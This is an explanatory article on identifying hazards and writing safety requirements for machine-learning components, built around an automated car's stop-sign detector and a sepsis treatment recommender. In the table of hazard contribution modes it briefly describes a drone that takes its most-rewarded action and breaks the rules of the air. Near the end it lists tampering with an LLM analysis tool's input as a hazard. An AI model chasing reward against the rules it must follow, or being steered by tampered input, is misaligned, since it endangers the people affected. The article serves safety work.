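# Hazard identification and safety requirements for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

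## What hazards and safety requirements are, and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Cars, aircraft, trains, ventilators and reactor controls are all safety-critical. Some of these systems now contain parts that engineers produced by machine learning (ML) instead of programming them rule by rule. In ML, an algorithm adjusts a part's internal numbers until its outputs roughly match a large set of examples. A common case is the software that finds road signs in a car's camera images. Engineers who build such a part into a car have to do hazard identification, which means finding out how the part could contribute to someone's injury. They also have to write safety requirements, which state what must hold for that contribution to stay acceptably small.

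### The basic terms

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines *harm* as physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. *Risk* combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so rare reactor meltdowns and frequent car crashes can be compared on the same scale. Under the report's definition, a system is safe when its risk, which need not be zero, is below the level that society tolerates in the given context. The tolerable level for the same aircraft can differ between airline and military use.

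A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI systems, takes this definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A car that rolls past a stop sign into an empty junction is in a hazardous state, even though it has hurt nobody. With a lorry on the crossing road, the same state leads to a collision. The car's engineers aim to prevent the hazard rather than the accident directly, because they can influence whether the car stops but not whether a lorry is coming. In the guide's format, a hazard statement names the system, the unsafe condition and the loss it can lead to. The statement for this example is "the automated car enters a stop-controlled junction without stopping, which can lead to a collision with crossing traffic".

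A *hazard cause* is anything that can bring the hazard about. Worn brakes are one cause of entering the junction. A missed stop sign is another, and it may have been missed because the training images, collected in summer, contained no signs with snow on them. A *safety requirement* is a checkable condition that must hold for the hazard to be acceptably controlled. "The detector shall be accurate" is not a safety requirement, because nobody could check whether it holds.

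### One missed sign

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies its method to a stop-sign detector in an automated car, and the same detector is the running example here. A video camera supplies images, and a pre-processing step evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each image. The object detector, which is the learned component, draws a box around each object it finds and assigns each box a class such as "car" or "stop sign". An object database combines these outputs with information from other channels and tracks where objects are. A decision component reads the database and chooses an action, which the brakes, accelerator and steering carry out.

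If the detector misses the stop sign in one image, the effect is small, because the camera captures many images of the sign during the approach and a later detection can still trigger braking. If the detector misses the sign for the whole approach, the database never contains a stop sign, so the decision component doesn't brake for it, and the car enters the junction at speed and collides with any traffic in its path.

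The same hazard can arise even when the detector works perfectly. The database has a finite capacity, so it has to merge and discard entries, and it might discard the sign. A correct detection can also lead to a different hazard, stopping without cause. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that detects a real sign but gets its position wrong, so that a sign meant for traffic on the exit appears to apply to the main carriageway. The car stops abruptly among fast traffic, and the typical accident is a rear-end collision.

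This is why a model has no hazards of its own. A detector outputs a list of boxes and class names, which can cause harm only through the system that uses it. If a highway authority uses the same detector to count its signs, a missed stop sign leaves the inventory one sign short. If the detector is in a car that also has a reliable map of stop signs, the car may well brake anyway. Paterson and colleagues therefore separate claims about the safety of an ML component from claims about its performance or reliability, because a safety claim makes sense only for a given system, role in that system, environment and set of hazards.

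According to *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), once engineers understand how the component can lead to a hazard, they can calculate how much its error probability adds to the probability that the function fails, and therefore to the probability of the hazard. The paper distinguishes an *error*, which is a single wrong answer, from a *failure*, in which the component can no longer perform its function as required. The calculation also has to include failures caused by the computer running the model.

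Engineers describe the environment in an *operational design domain* (ODD), which states the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. An ODD might include only dry motorways in daylight. It limits every requirement on the detector. If the ODD includes snow, snow-covered signs matter a great deal. If it excludes snow, the car has to detect when snow begins to fall. The National Academies point out that this detection may itself rely on an ML component, which can make its own errors. An ODD also doesn't list everything a car will meet within it. New kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing on public roads, and according to Paterson and colleagues, how to show that an ODD is complete is still being researched.

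### How the detector learns, and how it errs

The detector is built by *supervised learning*. Engineers assemble a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its *label*, the right answer. For a detector, the label consists of a box around each object and the object's class, and a person has usually drawn the box and named the class. Supervised learning assumes that some unknown function f connects images to right answers, y = f(x), and training searches for a function h that approximates f. An algorithm adds up the differences between h's answers and the labels to get a total called the loss, then changes h's parameters, of which there may be millions, to make the loss smaller. The detector is useful only if h generalises, meaning that it also works on images that were not in the training set. A small loss on the training images does not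 guarantee that. Some statistical theorems bound the error on new images, but they rest on assumptions that, as the National Academies note, are violated in practice.

A stop-sign detector can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a stop sign it misses. A *false positive* is a report of a stop sign where none exists, for instance on an advertising board. Suppose a set of test images contains 200 stop signs, and the detector makes 190 reports, of which 180 are correct. It has 20 false negatives and 10 false positives. *Recall* is the share of real signs it found, 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. *Precision* is the share of its reports that were correct, 180 out of 190, or about 95 per cent. Engineers can usually trade one against the other. If they let the detector report a sign on weaker evidence, recall rises and precision tends to fall.

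The right balance between false negatives and false positives depends on what each error can do to the car. A false negative can send it into a junction, and a false positive can get it hit from behind. The two percentages don't measure the risk of either collision, and they count every sign equally, whether it stands on the car's path or on a side street the car will never enter.

### What conventional safety engineering relies on

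For hand-written software, safety engineers can work from a specification, which states what each component must do. They can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. When something goes wrong, they can look for a *fault*, such as a broken connector or a wrong line of code. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, builds on these practices. Its users identify hazards at the vehicle level, set safety goals, and then avoid or control the hardware failures and design faults that could violate those goals.

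With a learned detector, engineers first lose at least part of the specification. They can still write that the car must stop at stop signs, and derive from this how often the detector may miss one. But they cannot write down what a stop sign looks like in the roughly six million pixel values of a high-definition colour image, so the training examples have to specify it instead. The National Academies state that training data specify ML components. This kind of specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every image the car might meet. Between the examples, safety depends on the model behaving smoothly, so that an image between two known ones gets an answer between theirs.

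Tracing is also harder. Engineers can list a network's parameters, but no parameter corresponds to "octagonal" or "red", and they can't tell from reading the parameters which kinds of sign the training data left out. Testing therefore has to do most of what code review does for conventional software.

A model's errors are statistical in the sense that engineers expect some from every model and can estimate how many. The National Academies compare a 2019 algorithm that correctly classified 97.0 per cent of images on the ImageNet benchmark with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The algorithm's error rate is thirty million times the baseline, but I would not rely on that ratio, because one figure counts benchmark images and the other describes whole systems.

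The committee's conclusion still holds without it: current ML methods alone will not close the gap, so engineers have to design a system that is safer than its model, for example by adding radar and lidar for cases where camera recognition fails. Because a stop sign's meaning is painted on its face, a map of known signs is probably a better second source than radar for recognizing one.

Statistical does not mean random, however. Suppose the detector misses a stop sign in one image out of ten. If the misses fell at random, the chance of missing the same sign in six successive images would be one in a million. But the six images show the same sign behind the same branch in the same light, and if the branch defeats the detector once it will probably do so six times. A second copy of the same model would not help, because it would miss the same images. The National Academies list several sources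 of such repeated errors:

- The training data may not cover part of the ODD. A detector trained on stop signs in moderate conditions has trouble with signs in harsh ones.
- Training lowers the overall error rate by accepting worse results on rare cases in exchange for better results on common ones.
- The model may rely on an accidental correlation. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on the snow in the background.
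- The people who labelled the images may have left out a box, placed it badly or chosen the wrong class.

### Harm with nothing broken

All of these cases can occur without a defect in any part of the car. The camera and processor can work, and the code can do what its authors intended, yet the car still drives into the junction. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes a human version of the problem, in which drivers grow complacent because they think the automation is smarter than it is, and people can come to harm without any malfunction. For this reason, it recommends a broader definition of hazard. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. This is the ISO 26262 definition with "malfunctioning" replaced by "hazardous".

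The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, a limit of the intended function that causes unsafe behaviour although nothing has broken. It can lie in the specification, as when the specification omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a camera's range is too short. An insufficiency has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. For example, a car may leave the factory with a detector that performs poorly in low sun. The triggering condition occurs when the sun is right behind a stop sign. The detector then misses the sign and the car fails to stop, which creates a hazard. Whether harm follows depends on the crossing traffic and on whether anyone can still bring the car under control.

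The same missed stop can thus fall under different standards, depending on its cause.

| Why the car did not stop | What kind of cause it is | Where ISO places it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's connector failed | Hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake deleted the sign from the object database | Software fault | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun defeated the detector | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
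| The driver switched on a motorway function in town | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448, with ISO 26262 |
| An attacker exploited a security weakness in the car | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The line between fault and insufficiency is partly a convention, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. Whether something counts as a fault depends on the specification, and a learned detector is specified partly by a set of images. If the engineers had written down that the detector must cope with low sun, its weakness would be a breach of a requirement. Treating insufficiencies as a separate category is still useful in practice, because it gives engineers a reason to look for triggering conditions when no part is broken. ISO says this matters particularly for functions that use machine learning. ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard and opened the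 study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

### Two disciplines and one chain

The National Academies see a cultural difference behind these technical ones. ML researchers have concentrated on how well single components score on benchmarks. They generally do not model the surrounding system, write formal specifications or examine how each part of a design could fail. Safety engineers do all of that, and their standards call for components that are interpretable, traceable, highly accurate and robust. All four properties are still research topics in ML. The National Academies committee found minimal interaction between the two communities as of the end of 2024.

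Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers judge detectors by different standards. Training normally minimises the average error over all images. A safety engineer also needs to know where the errors fall, because a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time could make all its errors at foggy junctions. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

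Existing methods join the two in a chain. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole system and trace them to causes in the learned component. They enter each hazard in a hazard log, a maintained record of what could go wrong and what controls it. Many causes require the same kind of work, such as better labelling or closer monitoring in operation, so engineers group the resulting safety requirements. They then turn each requirement into a measurable target. The measurements become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They also record links between the steps in both directions, so an engineer who finds the detector failing in fog can look up which hazard the failure relates to and which claims in the argument are no longer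 supported.

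## How hazards are identified when part of the system is learned

Engineers identify hazards for the whole car before they examine the detector. In the simplest version, they take each function of the car and ask what happens if the car doesn't perform it when it should, performs it when it shouldn't, or performs it wrongly. For braking at stop signs, the hazards include rolling into the junction and stopping suddenly on a motorway. Tracing these hazards to causes in the learned component is harder. Engineers have four established methods for this, all developed for other kinds of system, and some newer ones that adapt them to machine learning.

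### Guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry, where analysts asked what would happen if each pipe in a plant had no flow, more flow, less flow, or reverse flow. The method uses prompts called *guide words*, such as "no" and "more". Analysts apply each one to every parameter of the design, decide what the combination would mean in practice, and then look for its consequences and causes.

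In a car's perception system, the flow is information. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, apply HAZOP at the point where perception hands its results to the decision component. Those results make up the *world model*, the car's running description of its surroundings. The decision component has nothing else to check this description against, so even a correct decision rule can produce unsafe driving if the description is wrong enough. Molloy and McDermid kept most of the classical guide words and reinterpreted them for cameras and image-processing models. They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a car identifies objects matters less than what ends up in the world model. They added "intermittent" because of malfunctions on real roads. For the stop-sign detector, their guide words suggest deviations like these:

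| Guide word | Deviation in the detector's output | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No stop sign during the whole approach | Enters the junction at speed |
| As well as | A stop sign where none exists | Brakes without cause |
| Other than | The stop sign classed as a speed-limit sign | Drives on at the wrong limit |
| Reverse | The sign's sideways position has the wrong sign, left for right | Treats the sign as meant for other traffic |
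| Early | A report long before the sign matters | Slows where other drivers don't expect it |
| Late | A report too close to the stop line | Brakes hard, or overshoots the line |
| Intermittent | The sign present in some images and absent in others | Brakes in bursts, or loses the sign from its object database |

The analyst must specify the car's speed to define some of these. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so the detector is late if it first reports a sign at 25 metres. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 12 metres, so the same report is early enough.

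"Late" and "intermittent" both describe how the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 classified her. By Molloy and McDermid's account, the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. In the seconds before that, it repeatedly changed her class, each time discarding the record of her movement, and at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. The changing labels were dangerous because of how other software handled them. An analyst who looked only at the classifier might have dismissed them as a nuisance, so a HAZOP of a detector needs people who know the rest of the car.

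For each deviation, Molloy and McDermid record the hazard, the road situation, the consequences, the credible causes and any resulting safety requirement. Their causes cover the sensor (a malfunctioning camera), the model (incorrect interpretation of camera data) and the environment (something obscures the lane markings). Including environmental causes is a real improvement on listing only broken parts, but the entry for the model is much less detailed. In their tables for a lane-centring function, "incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears repeatedly as a single cause. For the stop-sign detector, that phrase would cover low sun, missing snow scenes in the training set and badly drawn label boxes, which all need different remedies.

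Molloy and McDermid consider the objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway, and respond with real driving cases, such as a Tesla that interpreted the moon as an amber traffic light. These cases show that the problems get past designers, but not that a HAZOP would have stopped them. The trial of the method, on a small delivery robot in a university building, was still under way when they wrote. They also analyse one type of sensor at a time and leave failures that affect several sensors together to later work.

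### Failure modes and fault trees

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers start with the components, list the ways each could fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the car. A camera's entry might be "ice on the lens", with the effect "no usable image" and the remedy "heat the lens". Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to treat first.

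FMEA works well for the camera. For the detector, an analyst can easily list "misses a stop sign" as a failure, but its frequency is hard to score. The detector might miss one sign in a thousand on clear days and one in five in snow, so a single score would reflect the local weather more than the detector. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it gives little help with combinations.

A *fault tree* is good at showing how events combine to cause a hazard. Engineers put the hazard at the top and work downward, asking at each level which events could produce the one above. They join the events with OR if any one is enough and with AND if all are needed. For the stop-sign car, "enters the junction without stopping" could follow from "brakes fail" OR "no stop sign in the object database". If the car also has a map of signs, the second event requires "detector misses the sign for the whole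 approach" AND "map lacks the sign". A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together cause the hazard but would not if any one were removed. Brake failure is a minimal cut set by itself, which means nothing in the design yet protects against it.

If the events in the tree have probabilities, the tree yields a probability for the hazard, but multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose the detector misses a sign for the whole approach once in 1,000 approaches, and the map lacks one sign in 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 approaches. But signs that the map lacks are often new or temporary, and temporary signs may also look unusual. If the detector misses one in 20 of the unmapped signs, the failures coincide once in 2,000 approaches, fifty times as often. Sensor failures can also be related. *Joint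 Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extended HAZOP to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and found that lidar shares many risk factors with cameras because both depend on similar physics. A fault tree that treats camera and lidar as independent will therefore underestimate the risk.

A conventional fault tree has no natural place for a detector that works as built but performs poorly in low sun. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 case study from Siemens, Zeller accounts for such cases by extending *component fault trees*. In these, each component has its own small tree and passes failures to its neighbours through defined inputs and outputs, so different experts can build different parts. Zeller adds a new kind of event, the *deficiency*, which combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that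 triggers it, for example "detector weak in low sun, and sun behind the sign". The resulting *component fault and deficiency tree* can include this deficiency alongside a fault such as a loose camera connector, and engineers can search for cut sets that combine the two.

The test case was PANORover, a small rover that brakes automatically. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and a fusion component combines the two. The team identified two hazards, collision and unintended stop, and built a tree element for every component from actuator to sensor. Zeller concludes that the method is feasible and that the cut sets show where mitigation is missing. He also acknowledges unsolved problems. It is sometimes better to keep the insufficiency and its trigger as separate events, and each new operating scenario can add hazards and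 make the model more complex.

The larger problem is that nobody yet had a way to assign probabilities to deficiencies. For low sun, engineers would need to know how often the sun is behind a stop sign on the car's routes and how often the detector then fails, and they could perhaps measure both. They can't measure a trigger that no one has thought of, so for now the tree is more useful for finding gaps than for calculating risk.

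### Unsafe control actions

Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the actions each controller can take, and the feedback it receives. In the stop-sign car, the decision component is a controller, braking is one of its actions, and the camera, detector and object database supply its feedback.

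Next, the engineers go through four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For braking, these are:

- The car does not brake although a stop sign applies to it.
- The car brakes on a motorway although no stop sign applies to it.
- The car brakes too late to stop before the line.
- The car releases the brakes before it has come to a stop.

For each unsafe action, analysts write scenarios that could cause it. A car might fail to brake at a stop sign because the detector missed the sign, the database discarded a correct detection, or the decision component assigned the sign to another lane. The decision component might also have commanded braking, but the driver overrode it with a foot on the accelerator. Each scenario leads to a constraint, such as "the database shall not discard a stop sign until the car has stopped for it or left the junction".

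Only one of those scenarios involves an error by the detector, and finding the others is the main reason to use STPA. Engineers who start from the detector's errors would probably miss the scenario in which a detection is discarded. But STPA doesn't give frequencies, and a scenario such as "the detector missed the sign" leaves the machine-learning questions unanswered. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer a model based on information flow for sensing. In their experience, STPA also has limitations where a driver and the automation share control, although engineers can extend its models to address them.

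### When a correct output is dangerous

FMEA and HAZOP both focus on outputs that deviate from what the designers intended. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from any output that can put the system in a hazardous state, whether or not it is wrong. They set three limits on an output's error, which need not coincide: a bound within which the output counts as accurate, a requirement beyond which it counts as failed, and a safety threshold beyond which it is unsafe. Suppose the engineers call a stop sign's estimated position accurate within 1 metre and acceptable within 3 metres, but at one junction a footpath crosses half a metre beyond the stop line. An estimate that is off by 0.8 metres there can count as accurate and meet the requirement, but still cause the car to stop with its bumper on the footpath.

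Smith and colleagues combine this with a second distinction, between performance the developers anticipated and performance they did not, which gives four *hazard contribution modes*. The stop-sign cases in the table illustrate each mode in the running example.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | A stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping model correctly locates old lane markings, and the car follows them | The detector correctly reports a sign that workers left standing after they rebuilt the junction |
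| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is | The detector places the sign too far ahead, and the car stops past the line |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone takes the action its training rewards most and banks left, where the rules of the air require right | The detector correctly reports a stop sign on the back of a lorry |
| Unexpected with error | A model misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | The detector misses a sign behind a branch that a storm has bent |

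The line between expected and unexpected contributions is not sharp. Once somebody has thought of the lorry, it becomes an expected case, and Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the two. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Developers can prevent many expected contributions by representing the dangerous conditions in the training data or by penalising them during training. For unexpected ones, they have to rely more on detecting trouble while the car drives and recovering from it. Smith and colleagues envision using the modes alongside FMEA and say that their list is incomplete. For the stop-sign team, the two "accurate" rows probably add the most, because measuring recall or precision would not reveal the modes they describe.

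### A checklist of what makes images hard

The entry "incorrect interpretation of camera data" lacks detail, and filling it in requires working out what makes images hard to interpret. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) did this for computer vision in general. Even at 640 by 480 pixels, there are about 10 to the power 739,811 different greyscale images, so testers can't cover them by sampling and need a list of the kinds of difficulty.

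The team modelled vision as information that travels from light sources through a medium such as air, off objects, into the camera's optics and electronics, and finally into an algorithm. Information can get lost at each step. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters in all, such as the transparency of the medium, and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each location, then compared and discussed their results. Because one combination can have several meanings, the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work involved nine computer vision experts over one year.

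One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines the guide word "more" with the number of light sources, meaning that a scene has more lights than expected. This can cause overexposure or leave too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that use shadows. The checklist also includes the guide word "temporal periodic", with the example of a light that flickers at 50 hertz. A stop-sign team working from memory would think of fog and snow, but it might not think of an illuminated sign that flickers in step with the camera and so appears dark in image after image.

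Unlike most hazard lists, this one has had some empirical testing. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues ran six algorithms for stereo matching, which estimates distance from two cameras, and found that they performed clearly worse at the listed hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) reports a correlation between images containing hazards from the list and images that were difficult for nine such algorithms. The experts were therefore largely right about what is hard for stereo matching. A learned sign detector may have other weaknesses, such as a reliance on backgrounds, that experts who reason about light and lenses would not predict.

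### The same error in different places

Analysts have to assign severity to a learned component's error together with the situation in which it occurs. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian walking along the pavement, nothing changes, because the car would have driven past her anyway, but the same error could make the car hit a pedestrian in its path. The situation also includes the car's speed and whether anyone could still prevent the collision.

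Molloy and McDermid discuss an image of a crossing in which a detector found one pedestrian and missed others, one partly hidden behind the person it found and two partly hidden behind trees. They say the behaviour is arguably still safe, because the detector found the person most at risk. This seems right for that moment, but once that person has crossed, someone the detector missed may be next in the road. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement is also harmless only while she stays there.

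Their tables include a column for the road situation, because the effect of an error depends on where it happens. A car that mistakes other markings for lane markings may end up on the hard shoulder of a motorway or, in a town, on the pavement. Covering each situation adds many rows, so Molloy and McDermid suggest analysing one driving scenario at a time and skipping guide words that only repeat earlier results.

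### Unsafe treatment of sepsis

In medicine, even identifying the unsafe action can be hard. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. For every four-hour block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses.

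*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) was a collaboration between the developers at Imperial College London and safety researchers from the University of York. Doctors don't agree on the right treatment for sepsis, so the team couldn't derive hazards from an agreed standard. Instead, it drew on clinical expert opinion and the literature to define four treatments that are dangerous in a particular context, then used the records to count how often doctors had given them.

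| Hazardous treatment | Decision points with a patient at risk | Share in which doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid, with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

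All four describe a treatment given or withheld in a stated context, which is the form of an STPA unsafe control action. None concerns timing, such as stopping a vasopressor abruptly, although checking each of the four STPA types would have raised the question of timing.

The 54 per cent is not a rate of medical mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, and suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it on purpose. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) likewise describes growing doubt that a single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis. The four scenarios are therefore approximations, and the data limit how good they can be. The data can also cause hazards. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*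 (2021) gives the example of electronic records that don't capture some fluid losses, so that a system may recommend more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

In three of the scenarios, the original AI Clinician recommended the hazardous treatments less often than doctors had given them. In the scenario with low pressure in the central veins, the difference was not statistically significant. The test assumes that the doctors' and the system's decisions are independent samples, but both concern the same patients, so the exact significance levels should be read with some caution.

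The team then used the scenarios to retrain the system. The original system's reward depended on whether the patient survived 90 days, and the team now also subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, a modest improvement of 12 per cent over the doctors. The estimated value of the system's treatment policy fell from 99.5 to 90, but some fall was inevitable because the new scoring subtracts penalties. These results come from past records, so they can't show that patients would do better.

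### Language models as assistants

Analyses like these take a lot of expert time, and many teams skip them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on products that contain machine learning, states that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards. It proposes using large language models (LLMs) to support FMEA and STPA.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe free software they built that uses LLMs to carry out STPA tasks. They tested it on real STPA models made by requirements engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Agreement with existing models is a reasonable first test, but it can't show whether an LLM's additional proposals are valid. Suppose experts have listed 40 unsafe control actions and an LLM proposes 50, of which 30 match. The LLM has found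 75 per cent of the experts' list. Its other 20 proposals may be nonsense or may be unsafe control actions that the experts overlooked, but a score based on matches counts them all as errors. The score also omits any unsafe control actions that neither the experts nor the LLM found.

A more informative trial would have experts alone, an LLM alone, and experts with an LLM analyze the same new system. Judges would rate each entry without knowing which group produced it, and the trial would record the hours each group spent. Using a system with a known accident history would also help, because the trial could check whether each group found the causes of the accidents. That system would have to be obscure, because the accident report may be in the LLM's training data.

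*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses another risk, that the analysis tool itself goes wrong unnoticed. Its authors built an LLM tool for STPA and then ran STPA on the tool, treating the LLM, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards they found include:

- an LLM call that the tool never logs
- a report that goes out by email while validation errors are still open
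- a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis

From these they derived 21 principles for the analysis the tool writes and 8 for the machinery around it, and tied each principle to a specific point in the code that enforces it. This makes it much easier to reconstruct how an analysis was produced, but it can't guarantee that the analysis is right, because a perfectly logged tool can still miss the discarded stop sign.

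Until more informative trials establish how many hazards LLMs miss, engineers would be wise to write their own list before consulting one. If they start from an LLM's list of fifty well-written entries, they may stop looking for other hazards.

### Whether a hazard list can be complete

A HAZOP can be complete in a narrow sense. The CV-HAZOP team could show that it had considered all 884 combinations of parameter and guide word, but not that its 52 parameters were the right ones or that its members had thought of every meaning of each combination. The checklist later grew to more than 1,000 entries. An STPA is limited in the same way by how the analysts diagram the controllers, and a fault tree by which hazards they put at the top.

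An analysis can cover every combination and still contain incorrect entries. In Molloy and McDermid's tables for automatic emergency braking, one row states that the car brakes too early if the radar overstates the distance to an obstacle. Another table in the same analysis correctly lists an overstated distance as a cause of braking too late, because the obstacle seems farther away than it is. As a result of the error, the first row records "driver frustration" instead of a potential collision. A reviewer would find this error by comparing the tables, but not by checking only that every cell was full.

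Engineers can use a method that biologists use to count fish to estimate how many hazards they have missed. Two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it has also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But a hazard that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other, so the true number missing is probably higher. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

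Molloy and McDermid describe how civil aircraft makers use accumulated experience to keep lists of known hazards for standard functions, and extend them when a design departs from the standard. The Airbus A380's actively steered landing gear, for example, added the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Car makers could build similar lists for functions such as lane keeping. This approach suits a learned detector less well, because retraining can change its behaviour without any visible change to the design.

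Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include in their safety argument templates for autonomous systems the claim that the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. Alongside it they place claims that engineers can support more directly, such as that the process was appropriate and the risk criteria were adequate. They also name untreated hazards as a typical reason to doubt a safety case. For the stop-sign car, the team could record which methods it used, who took part, which combinations it covered and how far separate analyses agreed. Critics can then challenge each of these points, which they could not do if the team only asserted that the list was complete. Hazards found after deployment will also test these points.

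## How a hazard log is built and kept

Engineers use a hazard log to record the hazards they identify. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military projects, the log also contains the possible accidents, the controls, the risk ratings and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, so some people find its name misleading. The log begins at the earliest stage of a project and continues for the system's whole life.

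### What an entry contains

The *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record* (2021), from Ireland's railway regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), lists the minimum contents of a hazard log entry. The table below adapts them to the stop-sign detector. The project, its figures and its document numbers are invented.

| Field | What engineers write in it | Illustrative entry |
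|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label that never changes | H1-1 |
| Hazard | The unsafe state of the whole car | Car enters a stop-controlled junction without stopping |
| Operating context | The conditions in which the hazard arises | Rural road, 80 km/h, fog |
| Causes | Whatever can bring the hazard about | Detector misses the sign for the whole approach |
| Consequence | The outcome that carries the highest risk | Fatal collision with crossing traffic |
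| Initial risk | Severity and likelihood before new controls | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Controls | Measures that prevent the hazard or limit the harm | More foggy training images; a map of stop signs |
| Linked requirements | The checkable conditions that implement the controls | R-12 (training data), R-31 (tests in fog), R-40 (map) |
| Evidence | Reports showing that the requirements hold | Fog test of model version 4.2; map survey still to come |
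| Residual risk | The rating once the controls work | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Owner | The people responsible for the risk and for each control | Safety lead; data lead and map lead for the controls |
| Status | Where the entry is in its life cycle | Open |

The Irish checklist has no field for causes, and its "origin" field is for the person or workshop that identified the hazard. A team with a learned component needs a causes field, because causes as different as a bad label and a loose cable can both make the car miss a sign. The Ministry of Defence's *Cassandra Guide*, a manual for the ministry's hazard log software, shows hazards, causes, accidents and controls as separate items. A team that stores causes separately can link one gap in the training data to every hazard the gap contributes to.

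The CRR requires a named owner for each risk, while the Ministry of Defence assigns an owner to each control, because one hazard may need a design change from the contractor and a new procedure from the users. The stop-sign team needs both kinds of owner. The map lead can deliver a good map and the data lead a better training set, but a risk owner still has to check whether the two together are enough.

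### Who opens and closes an entry

Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, only the log's administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else has read-only access. For complex projects, the CRR suggests keeping a separate list of proposed hazards, with the date, the source and the result of the analysis for each (for example, that the hazard duplicates an existing one).

A safety committee regularly reviews the outstanding issues. The administrator also updates the log when the design or operating environment changes, an incident occurs in testing, or new information arrives. Retraining the detector is a design change even if the code stays the same, so the log should record which model version each piece of evidence came from.

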